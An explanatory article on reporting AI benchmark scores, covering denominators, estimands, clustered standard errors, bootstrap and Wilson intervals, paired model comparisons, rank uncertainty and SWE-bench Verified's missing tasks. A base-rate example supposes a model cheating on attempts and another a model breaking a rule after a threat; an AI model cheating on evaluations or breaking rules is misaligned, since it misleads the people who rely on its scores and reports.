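# How to report AI benchmark scores: uncertainty, denominators and base rates

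## What a benchmark score is made of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Companies, governments and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, follow progress and judge risks, and the public usually sees the result as a single percentage. That percentage summarizes many attempts at many problems, and the people who report it have chosen which attempts to count and how to combine them. Two careful teams can therefore publish quite different figures from the same records without either figure being false.

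*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an article from the AI company Anthropic, treats evaluations as experiments and complains that the people who run them have largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments. An experiment produces an estimate with some error, but the usual practice is to print the highest score in bold without reporting that error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that statistical testing was rare. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% of those benchmark papers included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Many of the untested differences may well be real, but readers cannot tell from the papers which ones are.

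### One result, from raw data to headline

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 50 programming problems. Each problem is a *task*, or item. The model makes four *attempts*, or runs, at each task, which gives 200 attempts, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. The model passes 120 of them, and the laboratory announces a score of 60%. Its records look like this:

| Passes out of four | Number of tasks | Passed attempts |
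|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 120 |

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides any such evaluation into three steps: selecting the tasks, scoring the model on each, and combining the scores into one number. All three involve choices that the 60% figure doesn't show.

The model attempts each task four times because it may answer the same question differently each time. Setting the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, outputs still vary for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. The result of a single attempt therefore depends partly on chance, as well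 as on what the model can usually do.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) treats the thing under test as a whole configuration: the model, its tools, its budget, its stopping rule, the grader, and the "scaffold" (the prompts and control logic around the model). The 60% is the score of that whole configuration. Attributing it to the model alone would require testing each model with several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models.

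The grader matters as much. In the invented case it is a program, but elsewhere it may be a human expert or another language model. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web-browsing agents, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when experts labeled the agents' attempts, while GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini labeled the same attempts.

The next part of a score is its *denominator*, the set of tasks, attempts or answers over which a rate is calculated. The laboratory divided by 200 attempts. If 8 of the 80 failures were crashes of the testing machine and the laboratory had dropped them, it would have divided by 192 and reported 62.5%. If it had counted tasks, it could have reported that the model solved 42 of 50 at least once (84%, a measure called pass@k) or 20 of 50 every time (40%, called pass^k). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science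 warns that the way evaluators combine attempts at a task changes what they measure.

Statisticians call the quantity that a number should estimate its *estimand*. Reports omit this part of a score most often, and readers can't derive it from the arithmetic. Suppose 40 of the 50 tasks concern websites, where the model passed 112 of 160 attempts (70%), and 10 concern databases, where it passed 8 of 40 (20%). The overall score of 60% is the right estimate for a buyer whose work has the same four-to-one mix. A buyer who splits work evenly between the two should expect 45%, the average of 70% and 20%. Huang makes the same point about real leaderboards, where the same runs can support one score for the tasks as released and another for a different mix, and models may rank differently under the two.

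### Mean, median and maximum

With pass-or-fail marks the summary is nearly always a mean. Where tasks carry graded scores there is more room for choice. Take eight tasks on which an agent scores

4, 6, 9, 10, 10, 12, 19, 90.

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of tasks, here 160/8 = 20. The *median* is the middle score when the scores are sorted (or halfway between the middle two if the number of scores is even), here 10. The *maximum* is the highest score, here 90. The mean is the most useful of the three for someone who will give the agent many tasks picked at random from the list and cares about the total score. The agent scores at least the median on about half the tasks. The maximum shows only the best result, and it tends to rise with the number of tries even if the agent doesn't improve.

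The list is skewed, with one large score pulling the mean above the other seven. If the 90 were a 50, the mean would fall to 15 and the median would stay at 10. This stability is also a drawback, because the median would still be 10 if the three lowest scores were zeros, meaning the agent had failed completely on three of the eight tasks.

Researchers working on game-playing agents ran into this problem before those working on language models. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, researchers commonly tested agents on a suite of Atari video games. They rescaled each game's score so that 0 stood for random play and 1 for a human player, then published the mean or median across games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that both summaries can mislead and that the ranking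 of agents changed with the summary used. An agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, while a single game can dominate the mean. Rescaled scores on one Atari game ran above 50, and in a suite of 50 games, a single score of 50 adds a full point to the mean, as much as human-level play on every game would. Published results for two agents, CURL and SUNRISE, used maximum scores, which can't be fairly compared with other agents' scores at the end of training.

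Agarwal and colleagues recommended the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. On the list above it is 10.25, and it drops to 8 when the three lowest scores become zeros, so it reflects some of the failure that the median misses while ignoring the outlying 90. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still uses it as the main measure for Atari. But for an agent that must never fail badly, the discarded bottom quarter may be the part that matters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

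### The standard error and the 95% interval

Another 200 attempts would probably not have produced exactly 120 passes. The *standard error* is the typical size of this random error in an estimate. For a share p of n independent attempts,

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, in the same units as the score. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many attempts. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.24/200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

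Averages of many independent results roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a fact known as the central limit theorem, and 95% of that distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors thus gives a *95% confidence interval*, here 60% ± 6.8 points, or 53.2% to 66.8%. (With fewer than a few hundred data points this simple recipe becomes unreliable, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue.)

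The 95% describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If many laboratories ran such tests and each computed its interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that all the assumptions behind the calculation were correct. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 53.2% and 66.8%, because once the interval has been computed, the true value is either inside it or outside. Morey and colleagues, in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, trace the error to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. Computing a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value requires a further assumption, a prior distribution over the possible true values.

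Greenland and colleagues, in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list other misreadings that turn up in discussions of benchmarks. A 95% interval does not refute the values outside it, because it may rest on a faulty assumption. It also won't generally contain 95% of repeat results. If two studies are equally precise and conditions are ideal, the first study's interval has an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the results is statistically significant, so a claim that one model beats another needs an interval for the difference itself, preferably from a paired comparison on the same tasks. Training only partly protects against these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies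 with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group.

Readers can safely treat the interval as the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, if the assumptions hold. One of those assumptions fails in the invented example.

### When 200 attempts are fewer than 200

The ±6.8 points rest on the assumption that the 200 attempts are independent. But four attempts at the same task are related, because a model that has failed the task three times will probably fail it a fourth time. Statisticians call a group of related observations a *cluster*.

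In the extreme case, all four attempts at a task always agree, so the model would pass 30 tasks on every attempt and fail the other 20 on every attempt. The score is still 60% and the log still has 200 lines, but three of every four attempts add no information, which leaves only 50 observations. The standard error is √(0.24/50) = 0.069 and the interval is about ±13.6 points, twice as wide as before.

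Real results usually fall between these extremes. Miller describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" that runs from full independence to full agreement. When every task has the same number of attempts the calculation is easy: average the attempts at each task first, then treat the task averages as the data. If sᵢ is the average for task i, s̄ the overall mean and n the number of tasks,

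SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

The squared differences in the laboratory's records add up to 7.5, so the standard error is √(7.5/(50 × 49)) = 0.055.

| How attempts at the same task behave | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | ±6.8 points |
| As in the laboratory's records | about 78 | ±10.8 points |
| Always in agreement | 50 | ±13.6 points |

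Tasks can form clusters too. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and the mathematics benchmark MGSM asks the same question in several languages. Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test, 1.88 times on MGSM, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The correction is worth computing because its size is hard to guess in advance.

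More attempts at the same tasks can reduce only part of the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Repetition averages out only the prediction noise. If the laboratory runs another 200 attempts on the same 50 tasks, the interval should narrow from ±10.8 to about ±10.3 points, and even endless repetition would narrow it only to about ±9.7. If it runs those 200 attempts on 50 new tasks of the same kind instead, the interval should narrow to about ±7.7.

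Even if a model always gives the same answer to a given question, its score has data noise. In Wang's example, two such models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The number each model gets right has a standard deviation of about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of two questions is poor evidence that one model is better.

The intervals of ±10.8 and ±13.6 points assume that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from a larger set, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". They describe the uncertainty in the average score over that larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this average generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed tasks. For a reader who cares only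 about these 50 tasks, there would be no random error if repeated attempts at each task always agreed. Benchmark tasks are also not always drawn at random. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 27% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever tasks are easily available, and standard errors don't correct for any bias this introduces.

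The simple formulas above do not apply to a median or an interquartile mean, so analysts use the *bootstrap*. They draw one of the 50 tasks at random, along with its four results, put it back, and repeat until they have 50 draws. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the score for this sample, then repeat the whole process several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. For the mean of the laboratory's results, it would be about ±10.8 points, though Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean when there are many questions.

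The units a bootstrap resamples determine what uncertainty its interval covers. Resampling single attempts from all 200 would ignore the clusters and give the misleading ±6.8 again. Agarwal and colleagues used a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game and keeps the list of games fixed. Their intervals therefore include random variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of games.

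### What to compare it with, and how to put it

Even a precise score means little without a comparison. Miller remarks that a score usually makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores. Human results and the score expected from guessing can also serve as comparisons. A score of 30% is weak on a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, but might be remarkable on problems that most experts can't solve.

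Two comparison figures matter especially for rare or worrying behaviour. A *base rate* is how common something is in the population to which a result is applied. If one attempt in a hundred involves cheating, and a detector catches 90% of cheating attempts but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, only about 15% of the attempts it flags will involve cheating. A *control rate* is how often a behaviour occurs without the condition thought to cause it. If a model breaks a rule in 30% of attempts after a threat and in 28% without one, the estimated effect of the threat is 2 percentage points rather than 30.

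Five questions, then, apply to any reported score:

1. What does it estimate?
2. Over what denominator?
3. With what uncertainty?
4. Compared with what?
5. Stated in which words?

The invented result comes with no comparison, so nobody can fairly call it strong or weak. The laboratory could fairly write: "In four attempts at each of 50 programming tasks, the model and its scaffold passed 60% of attempts (95% interval 49% to 71%, allowing for repeated attempts at the same task)." The model solved 42 tasks at least once, 32 at least twice, 26 at least three times and all four times for 20 tasks. None of these counts is 30, which is 60% of 50, so the shorter claim that the model solves 60% of the tasks would be wrong.

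## The interval around an average: a graduate science test

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, with four options per question. It has 198 questions, few enough that *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of how faithfully AI models report their own reasoning, could put all of them to 12 models. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a model that moves from 90% to 91% has answered two more questions correctly.

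In February 2026 NIST published an analysis of 22 leading models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. In it, Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators often don't specify what a percentage score on such a test estimates, and that the width of the interval around the score depends on what is being estimated.

### Two accuracies and two intervals

Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on these 198 questions, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in the test. The share of correct answers is a reasonable estimate of both, but its likely error is different for each.

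To see why, let xᵢ be the chance that a model answers question i correctly. The two kinds of noise that Wang separates then correspond to two variances. Prediction noise comes from the variance *within* questions, W, which is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). Data noise comes from the variance *between* questions, B, which is the variance of the xᵢ themselves. With n questions and K attempts at each,

SE (benchmark accuracy) = √( W / (nK) )

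SE (generalized accuracy) = √( (B + W/K) / n ).

The formula for benchmark accuracy omits B because the questions stay fixed. The interval for generalized accuracy is therefore wider, unless all questions are equally hard for the model.

A hypothetical model scores 80% on the 198 questions, with ten attempts at each, and its W and B are both 0.08. A second model, with similar variances, scores 77%. Mostly the same questions are hard for both models, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across questions.

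| What the interval describes | The 80% score | The lead of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±1.2 points | ±1.8 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±4.1 points | ±4.3 points |

One model can have a clear lead over another in benchmark accuracy without a proven lead in generalized accuracy. NIST notes that this may be true of some pairs of real models on GPQA Diamond. The developer of the higher-scoring model could fairly write that it does better on GPQA Diamond, but not that it is better at graduate science questions in general.

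Most readers care about the broader claim. Wang thinks measuring the noise on a fixed set of questions is enough only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. On most benchmarks, the particular questions matter only as a sample of something larger.

An interval for the wrong quantity can miss the true score far more often than its nominal level implies. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate computer applications, using success rates calibrated to real evaluations. When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling the environment configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and coverage reached 95% only when the bootstrap also resampled the scenarios.

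### Three ways to compute the interval

NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the study, compares three methods on GPQA Diamond. Their point estimates are similar, but their intervals are not.

| Method | Main assumptions | Interval on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average: the standard deviation of the results divided by √n | The questions are independent random draws from a wider set | Much too wide for benchmark accuracy; valid for generalized accuracy, but the widest of the three |
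| Regression-free: several attempts at each question, averaged question by question | Attempts at a question are independent; for generalized accuracy, the questions are also random draws | Narrower for both accuracies |
| Generalized linear mixed model (GLMM): a fitted equation for the chance of a correct answer | As for the regression-free method, plus the form of the equation and the distribution of question difficulty | The narrowest for generalized accuracy |

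With one attempt at each question, the simple average would give the invented model an interval of ±5.6 points. That interval is appropriate for generalized accuracy, and ten attempts per question would reduce it to ±4.1. For benchmark accuracy it is far too wide, because it includes the uncertainty from sampling questions even though the questions are fixed. Without a regression, an evaluator needs repeated attempts to compute a better interval for benchmark accuracy, since one answer per question can't show how consistent the model is.

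A GLMM goes further by describing where the variation comes from. In its simplest form, the equation is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The analyst usually assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution, and estimates its spread from the data. Generalized accuracy is then the average of p over the whole distribution of difficulties, including questions that nobody has written. The narrower interval comes at the price of these assumptions. If a benchmark really consists of very easy and nearly impossible questions with little in between, a bell curve describes it poorly, and the interval may be wrong. NIST claims the gain only for well-specified models, and points out that a GLMM offers some ways of checking its own assumptions.

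These models also estimate the difficulty of every question. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for language models, or perhaps the labels are inaccurate even for people. An evaluator looking for faulty questions could start with those whose estimated difficulty is surprising.

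The split between W and B also helps evaluators decide how to extend a test, as NIST illustrates with two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their success varied more from one penguin question to another. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore favour new questions for the penguin task and repeated attempts for the fallacy task.

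Miller calculates how quickly the benefit of repeating each question shrinks. If the xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent. In a true-or-false version of this example, a temperature of zero turns every xᵢ into 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is no more precise than one from a single attempt per question at the normal temperature.

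### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose that models A and B each answer the 198 questions once, with these results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 170 | 12 |
| A wrong | 6 | 10 |

Model A has 182 correct answers (91.9%) and model B has 176 (88.9%), a gap of 3.0 points. Someone who sees only the two percentages has to treat them as independent. The standard errors are 1.94 and 2.23 points, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 2.96 points. The 95% interval for the gap is 3.0 ± 5.8 points.

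Someone who has the individual answers can do better. On 180 questions the models had the same result, so those questions count as differences of zero. Only the 18 disagreements favour either model. If A wins b of them and B wins c, the standard error of the paired difference is

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²/n) / (n(n − 1)) ).

With b = 12, c = 6 and n = 198, the standard error of the difference is 2.14 points, and the interval is 3.0 ± 4.2, or −1.2 to 7.2. Pairing removes the noise from questions that are easy for both models or hard for both, but the interval still includes zero, so this result doesn't establish which model is better.

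A simple check that doesn't rely on the normal distribution gives the same result. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 18 tosses split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24% of the time. A would have to be right in at least 14 of the 18 disagreements for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. A fair report would be: "Model A answered 182 of 198 questions correctly and model B 176, a difference of 3.0 points (95% interval −1.2 to 7.2), which does not establish that either is better."

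Calculating the standard error of a paired difference requires each model's answers to individual questions, which published reports rarely include. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, this standard error is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, which can be used instead. For models near 90% on GPQA Diamond, this gives an interval of ±4.2 points, the same as the calculation above. As a rough guide for reading a press release, a lead of less than about four points at that level is weak evidence that one model is better if each model attempted each question once.

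Repeated attempts can help more with a comparison than with a single score. When two models tend to miss the same questions, comparing them question by question cancels most of the variation between questions. This leaves mainly the inconsistency of their answers, which averaging over repeated attempts reduces. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang's figures show that for models scoring about 50%, an unpaired comparison detects a difference of 11 points, a paired one detects 8 points, and a paired one averaged over many attempts detects 2 to 4 points. Miller recommends that technical reports give the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

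An error bar on a chart may show one standard error in each direction or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually plot standard errors and often fail to label them. When the bars for two scores are equally long and just touch, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.16 if the bars show one standard error, which is very little evidence of a difference, and about 0.006 if they show 95% intervals, which is strong evidence.

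Arawjo found that the data company Scale AI called its bars only a "range", and that the research institute Epoch AI identified its bars as standard errors in just two views of its data. Anthropic wrote that it had computed error bars by bootstrap sampling "within problems", but didn't say whether they were standard errors or intervals. Resampling within problems keeps the list of problems fixed, so such bars would describe benchmark accuracy. The only report Arawjo found that plotted and labeled 95% intervals was by the evaluator METR. Miller's preferred format, a standard error in parentheses beneath the score, is less likely to mislead, because a reader can double it and isn't tempted to judge by eye whether bars overlap.

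### When the test is much shorter

The intervals in the last few paragraphs use the normal approximation, which works acceptably for 198 questions but fails on short tests, most obviously when a model gets everything right. For 30 correct answers out of 30, p(1 − p) is zero, so the standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same result, since every resample also contains 30 correct answers. Yet a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

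The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this with a small change. The usual formula computes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method asks, for every possible true value p, whether the observed score p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, and computes the standard error from p itself. The ends of the interval are the solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / n.

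When p̂ = 1, the lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 30/33.84 or 88.6% for 30 questions. Two other methods give almost the same answer:

| Method | 95% interval for 30 correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula, or bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial calculation) | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, with a uniform prior | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The uniform prior in the Bayesian calculation treats every true accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test.

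Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should. Coverage was worse on the shorter tests, and the bootstrap also did poorly. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every length, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) later found that the usual formula and the basic bootstrap, the methods most people use, had the worst coverage of those it tested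 on classifiers.

For model A's 182 correct answers on GPQA Diamond, the usual interval is 88.1% to 95.7% and Wilson's is 87.3% to 95.0%, so the choice moves each end by less than a percentage point. The choice matters more as models approach a perfect score. At 196 correct answers, the usual formula gives an impossible upper end of 100.4%, while Wilson's interval is 96.4% to 99.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should use the better methods everywhere, because they are just as easy to apply and do no worse on long tests. They answer the objection that Bayesian methods are slow by pointing out that the extra computation is negligible compared with running the models. To address the concern that the results depend on the prior, they simulated models that were better or worse than the uniform prior implies. The Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least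 as often as the usual ones.

The argument is convincing for single scores but less so for comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and very few of them fit the data from a longer test. GPQA Diamond has more than 125 questions, so Miller's paired formula or the coin-toss calculation is safer for comparing scores on it. Arawjo also notes that GLMMs are hard to fit to small data sets, which limits NIST's method on short tests.

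In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on three mathematics tests, including AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a 2024 American school competition. They repeated each evaluation 20 times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed 9.1 points, so the larger ones are probably ranges. Several research groups had reported that extra training improved one small model on AIME'24, but the gains all fell within the range of scores that the original model achieved with different seeds.

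Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. This is good advice for estimating accuracy on a benchmark, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of the 30 questions. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four related models with 64 attempts per question, and repeating the whole experiment changed the AIME scores by at most 1.4 points. But the same models scored 7 to 17 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam. The 2025 questions may have been harder, the 2024 questions may have leaked into the training data, or the draw of 30 questions may have been unlucky, and making 64 attempts per question can't show which explanation is right.

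### Ranks instead of scores

If the level of a score is so unreliable, perhaps the order of the models is better to report. Looking back on the field in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Accuracies don't carry over from one data set to another, even a similar one, but rankings often do. When researchers took the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s and trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a data set built to resemble ImageNet only in size, the models came out in the same order as on ImageNet.

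A study by Recht and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The Stanford researcher Koyejo cites it in *Compass and certificate* as the cleanest evidence. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and found that the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their order hardly changed.

Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair. One reason is that developers train their models on huge, differing text collections, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training happened to include more material resembling the test. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Another reason is that many leaderboards combine results from many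 tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

A ranking also has sampling error, which leaderboards seldom show. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to build an interval for a rank. The analyst tests every pair of models and counts how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If 2 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 9 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 3rd to 6th. The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. NIST's 22 models form 231 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would still produce about 12 false positives.

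Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated each of the 570,000 results per model as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals widened and any of three models could have been fourth. The average differences between models were identical in the two analyses, but the ranking applied to a different population in each. Reporting ranks instead of scores therefore still requires choosing between a fixed test and a wider one.

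Ranks also hide the size of a difference. With enough data, even a lead of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant and gives the two models separate ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest an indifference margin, such as 2 points, below which models count as equivalent in practice. For the two models on GPQA Diamond, the rank interval would be 1st to 2nd for both. That is a fair summary, but a reader deciding whether a model is good enough for some purpose still needs the score.

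### Errors outside the interval

Every method above assumes that the test was run sensibly and that the answers reflect what it is supposed to measure. This assumption can fail on GPQA Diamond, where some open-source testing programs always list the correct answer as option A. Zhu and colleagues tested four small models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 64 attempts per question, and moved the correct answer to other positions or changed the order of the option letters. Most of these changes shifted the score by more than 5 points, while repeating the original test shifted it by at most 0.7. The models generally did best when the correct answer came first. A default setting could therefore put a score off by five points even when the evaluator reports it to within one point. Stronger models may be less sensitive to how the options are arranged, but an interval computed from one arrangement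 can't show whether they are.

Leaked questions are worse, because they make a result look more precise. If a model has seen some of the questions and answers in training, its score rises, and a score closer to 100% has a smaller standard error. A leak that raised a model's score from 80% to 95% would narrow its interval on 198 questions from ±5.6 to ±3.0 points. The formulas for generalized accuracy don't correct for this, since they assume that the model's success on the test questions is typical of its success on others. Only new questions or evidence about the training data can test that assumption.

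Finally, a test may not measure what its readers care about. Choosing the right answer from four options is a narrow part of scientific work, and a model that does it very well could still plan experiments badly. Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A developer checking whether the latest version has improved needs only a rough sense of direction, and bears most of the consequences of a mistake. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release needs the level of the score to predict how the system will behave in use, and other people bear the consequences if it doesn't. More questions and more attempts would make the GPQA Diamond score more precise for both, but the regulator would still need separate evidence that the score predicts anything outside the test.

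## Which tasks are counted: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI programming, has 500 tasks, but published scores have covered 477, 484, 489 or all 500 of them. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, every model answers the same 198 questions.

Each task comes from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then run the changed code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already passed and should still pass, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

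The 500 tasks come from a larger set called SWE-bench, in which many issues were vague and many tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. This removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 from the rest.

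### Why the denominators differ

| Report | Tasks counted | Tasks missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 |
| Epoch AI, its own tests | 484 | 16 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | 500 | 0 |

Evaluators omit some tasks for technical reasons. Each task needs a machine with the right versions of Python and its libraries, which are often old, and on the wrong machine the tests fail whatever the model does. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5 a score of 74.9% and omits 23 tasks "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". The newsletter Data Phoenix reports that the 489 tasks used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were those compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute dropped 16 tasks that didn't run reliably, typically because a test needed network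 access or a project was incompatible with the libraries the task specified. For later releases, Anthropic fixed such problems and used all 500 tasks.

OpenAI published the names of its 23 missing tasks, and *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a study of leaked benchmark answers, describes faults in three of them. In one, the human-written reference solution fails, so a model's failure on that task would not measure its programming ability. Another has a test that passes or fails unpredictably, and a third lacks some file paths.

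### Bounds for the missing tasks

A reader can still work out how much the omission could matter. If a model scores p on m tasks out of N, its score on all N tasks must lie between

pm / N (if it fails every missing task) and (pm + N − m) / N (if it passes every one).

GPT-5 passed 74.9% of 477 tasks, which is about 357.3 tasks. (No whole number of passes out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so this is probably an average over several runs.) If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored 357.3/500, or 71.5%, on the full benchmark. If it had passed them all, it would have scored 380.3/500, or about 76%. The gap between these bounds always equals the missing share of the benchmark, here 4.6 points. Most of the gap lies below the published score because that score is above 50%.

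The true effect is probably much smaller. If q is the model's success rate on the missing tasks, then

score on all N tasks = p − (p − q)(N − m) / N.

The omission matters only if the missing tasks are much harder or easier than the rest. Epoch AI checked this using published results for GPT-5 Mini on all 500 tasks. The model scored 59.9%, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks Epoch excludes, which implies that it solved about 10 of the 16, nearly the same rate as on the other tasks. Excluding the 16 could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if a model solved all of the other 484 tasks and none of the 16. Models on the same leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

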